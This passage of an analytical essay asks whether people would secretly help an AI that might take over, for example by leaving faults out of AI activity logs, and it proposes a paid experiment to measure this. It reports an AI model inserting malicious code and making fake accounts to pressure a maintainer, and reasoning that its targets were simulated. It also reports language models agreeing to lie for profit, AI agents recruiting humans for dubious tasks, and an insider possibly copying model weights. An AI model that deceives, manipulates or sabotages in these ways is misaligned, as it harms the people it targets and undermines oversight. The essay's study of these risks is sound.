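Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and removed the post, and LessWrong banned discussion of it for several years. He later called removing the post "a huge mistake". The exchange in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* mentions one person at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) who had "terrible nightmares" about such punishment. But *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* stresses that other LessWrong users did not generally accept the argument, a point press accounts tend to leave out.

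The main objection is that an AI gains nothing by carrying out the punishment. Once it exists, people's past inaction can no longer prevent it, torturing them would use up resources, and an AI that had won completely would have no future helpers to impress. Yudkowsky added that an AI has a motive to blackmail only people who think about the blackmail in detail and might give in. The wiki article *Roko's basilisk* quotes his later view that rational agents ignore such threats.

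*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the threat could still grip some readers because people aren't always rational. The nightmares support this to some extent. They also matter because the person who had them worked at an institute concerned with advanced AI and was closer to being an insider than anyone in a politeness survey. The payoff model predicts that someone who expects terrible punishment for loyalty will hedge even at very low odds. This person apparently did expect such punishment, or at least couldn't stop thinking about it.

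The published accounts of the basilisk describe fear, but nobody in them secretly does the AI a favour. Such a favour would also be hard to detect. The basilisk demands help with building AI, which is legal and often very well-paid work, so it would be hard to tell an engineer who took it up out of terror from one who had other reasons.

### Doing what an AI asks

A misaligned AI might ask someone to do something specific, such as make a false entry in a log. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott tested requests of this kind in a 2024 study cited in the review *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025). In four experiments with about 1,700 people, employees were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

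This counts against the idea that people will easily do wrong for an AI. But the supervisors in such a study represent the employer, so employees who obey them are serving the incumbent, and nobody has to choose between the company and the AI.

In one setting, trusting an AI was not enough to change what people did with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups.

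Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent tried only to benefit the user, while the other two pursued hidden objectives, one of them using established psychological tactics. The agents with hidden objectives influenced users' decisions, but this doesn't show hedging, because the users didn't know the agents had objectives of their own. A hedger must at least suspect that a power has aims, because he is trying to earn its gratitude.

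The largest body of evidence concerns requests from people to machines. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could earn more by misreporting a result, such as the roll of a die. The research included 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants, according to Rahwan (2025) in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*. Discover's *AI Supports Dishonesty in Humans* reports that 95 percent of people were honest when they reported for themselves. Fewer than half were honest when they trained an AI on examples and let it report for them, and 16 percent were honest when they gave the AI only a vague goal such as "maximize earnings".

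The researchers also told both people and language models to lie for somebody else's profit. Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?* reports that the models complied 98 percent of the time and that people were much less willing.

These participants used the AI as a tool and owed it nothing. Their behaviour is still relevant to hedging because they found dishonesty much easier when they never had to spell it out. An engineer who would refuse to delete a warning might tell an AI assistant to "get the review finished by Friday" and not ask what happened to the warnings. This would give her an even better excuse than an ordinary omission, though it would be a hedge only if she expected some AI to repay her.

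### AI agents as employers and impostors

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent could commit physical crimes this way, because hiring a person gives it the use of that person's hands and car.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February. The tasks had drawn 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Some of the work was dubious, such as creating accounts under false pretences or posing as someone else. Ninety-nine of the tasks came through software connections, although a human could have been behind any of them.

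The applicants could not have been courting an AI, because they had no reliable way of knowing whether they were dealing with one. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used software connections. The applicants wanted $25 now, and it did not matter to them whether AI would one day run the world.

Many people who sought paid work from AI agents on RentAHuman probably weren't paid. One researcher followed an Instagram page as a task required, sent a screenshot as proof and never received an acceptance or a payment. A reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). JURIST points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so it is unclear whom an unpaid worker could hold responsible. If an AI's promise of $25 is this unreliable, a promise about life after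 a takeover should be much harder to believe.

RentAHuman's own description on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions trials that include an AI-managed laundromat. Staff at a business like that would presumably know that an AI was in charge, so it might be a better place to look for people trying to win an AI's favour. But the AI would already be their boss, rather than one they might have in the future.

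An AI can also try to get help by pretending to be human. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported in October that, in a cybersecurity test that July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The test ran with open internet access and some safeguards off, and most runs went as intended.

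The maintainer was not seeking the model's favour, and the fake accounts were meant to hide that an AI was involved at all. The model may not have believed he was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that in simulated repetitions of the test the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. The incident is evidence about what an AI might do to people, and it suggests one reason hedgers could be less valuable to an AI than they were to the Allies in 1943. An AI that can invent supporters has less need to recruit real ones, at least until someone checks whether the supporters exist.

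### Campaigns to keep a retired model

Some people take an AI's side against its developer. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and in October a campaign called Keep4o was still asking for it back. 量子位's Chinese article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes the latest proposal. A supporter called BlueBeba wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, which he compared to keeping the finished dish without asking for the recipe.

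The campaigners act out of attachment to GPT-4o. They write under their usual online names, ask the company directly, and don't expect GPT-4o to rule anyone or reward them. If anything, they see themselves as protecting it. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition against the retirement of ChatGPT's older voices, is mainly about practical needs such as work, education and accessibility rather than affection.

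Attachment could still matter for security if someone inside the company felt it. An employee with access could try to do secretly, by copying the weights, what Keep4o wants OpenAI to do openly. But this attachment does not depend on the AI's chances of winning, so evidence of it is not evidence of hedging.

### An experiment that could measure hedging

The payoff model is simple enough to turn into a paid experiment. Each participant starts with $10 and checks an AI system's activity log for a "company". The log contains one obvious fault, which the participant can either report or leave out. The AI always learns what the participant chose, but the company learns of an omission only if a lottery selects that participant for an audit. A second lottery then decides whether the company or the AI controls the final payments.

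If the company wins, it pays another $10 to everyone it hasn't caught. If the AI wins, people who reported the fault get nothing more, while those who kept quiet have been promised $6. Anyone the audit catches loses the original $10 and gets nothing else, whoever wins.

The experimenters would vary the AI's chance of winning (0, 10, 40 or 75 percent), the risk of an audit, and the chance that the AI pays what it promised. They would tell participants all of these numbers, so they would not have to deceive anybody. A participant who cared only about average earnings would start leaving out the fault at these points:

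| Audit risk | Chance that the AI keeps its promise | AI's chance of winning at which omission starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 100 percent | 16 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 percent | 100 percent | 59 percent |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 91 percent |

When the AI has a 10 percent chance, nobody of this type should hide the fault. At 40 percent they should hide it only if audits are rare, and at 75 percent they should hide it in every case except the last. Real people won't be this exact, but if omissions hardly changed between rows, the calculation would be a poor guide to what people do.

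The rounds in which the AI cannot win measure how often participants leave out the fault for reasons other than hedging, such as carelessness or a dislike of reporting faults. If 12 percent leave it out in those rounds and 30 percent do so when the AI has a 40 percent chance of winning, hedging probably accounts for about 18 percentage points. Neither the experimenters nor a real employer could still tell which individuals were hedging.

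Other participants should play the same game with a human rival instead of an AI. Without this comparison, a high rate of omission might show only that people wanted the money. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between omission rates of 20 and 30 percent, at the usual 5 percent threshold, would require about 290 people per group. Two kinds of rival and four combinations of audit risk and promise make eight groups, or about 2,300 people.

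A further version could let an actual language model decide whether to pay the $6, without stating the odds. If audits are rare and people start hiding the fault at around 30 percent instead of 16, they are acting as if the model had an even chance of paying. This would measure their trust in an AI's promise better than asking them. The experiment could also vary whether the auditor is a human or an AI, since companies increasingly use AI to monitor their staff. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) already examines how dishonesty depends on which of the two is checking.

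The experiment might well find more hedging than a real workplace would, because participants risk ten dollars rather than prison and have little reason to be loyal to a company that exists for half an hour. It could also find less, because a lottery can't frighten people the way Roko's basilisk frightened someone at the Singularity Institute. Staff at AI companies would be better subjects than online volunteers, but only if their employers never saw the individual results. Otherwise they would report every fault to look loyal.
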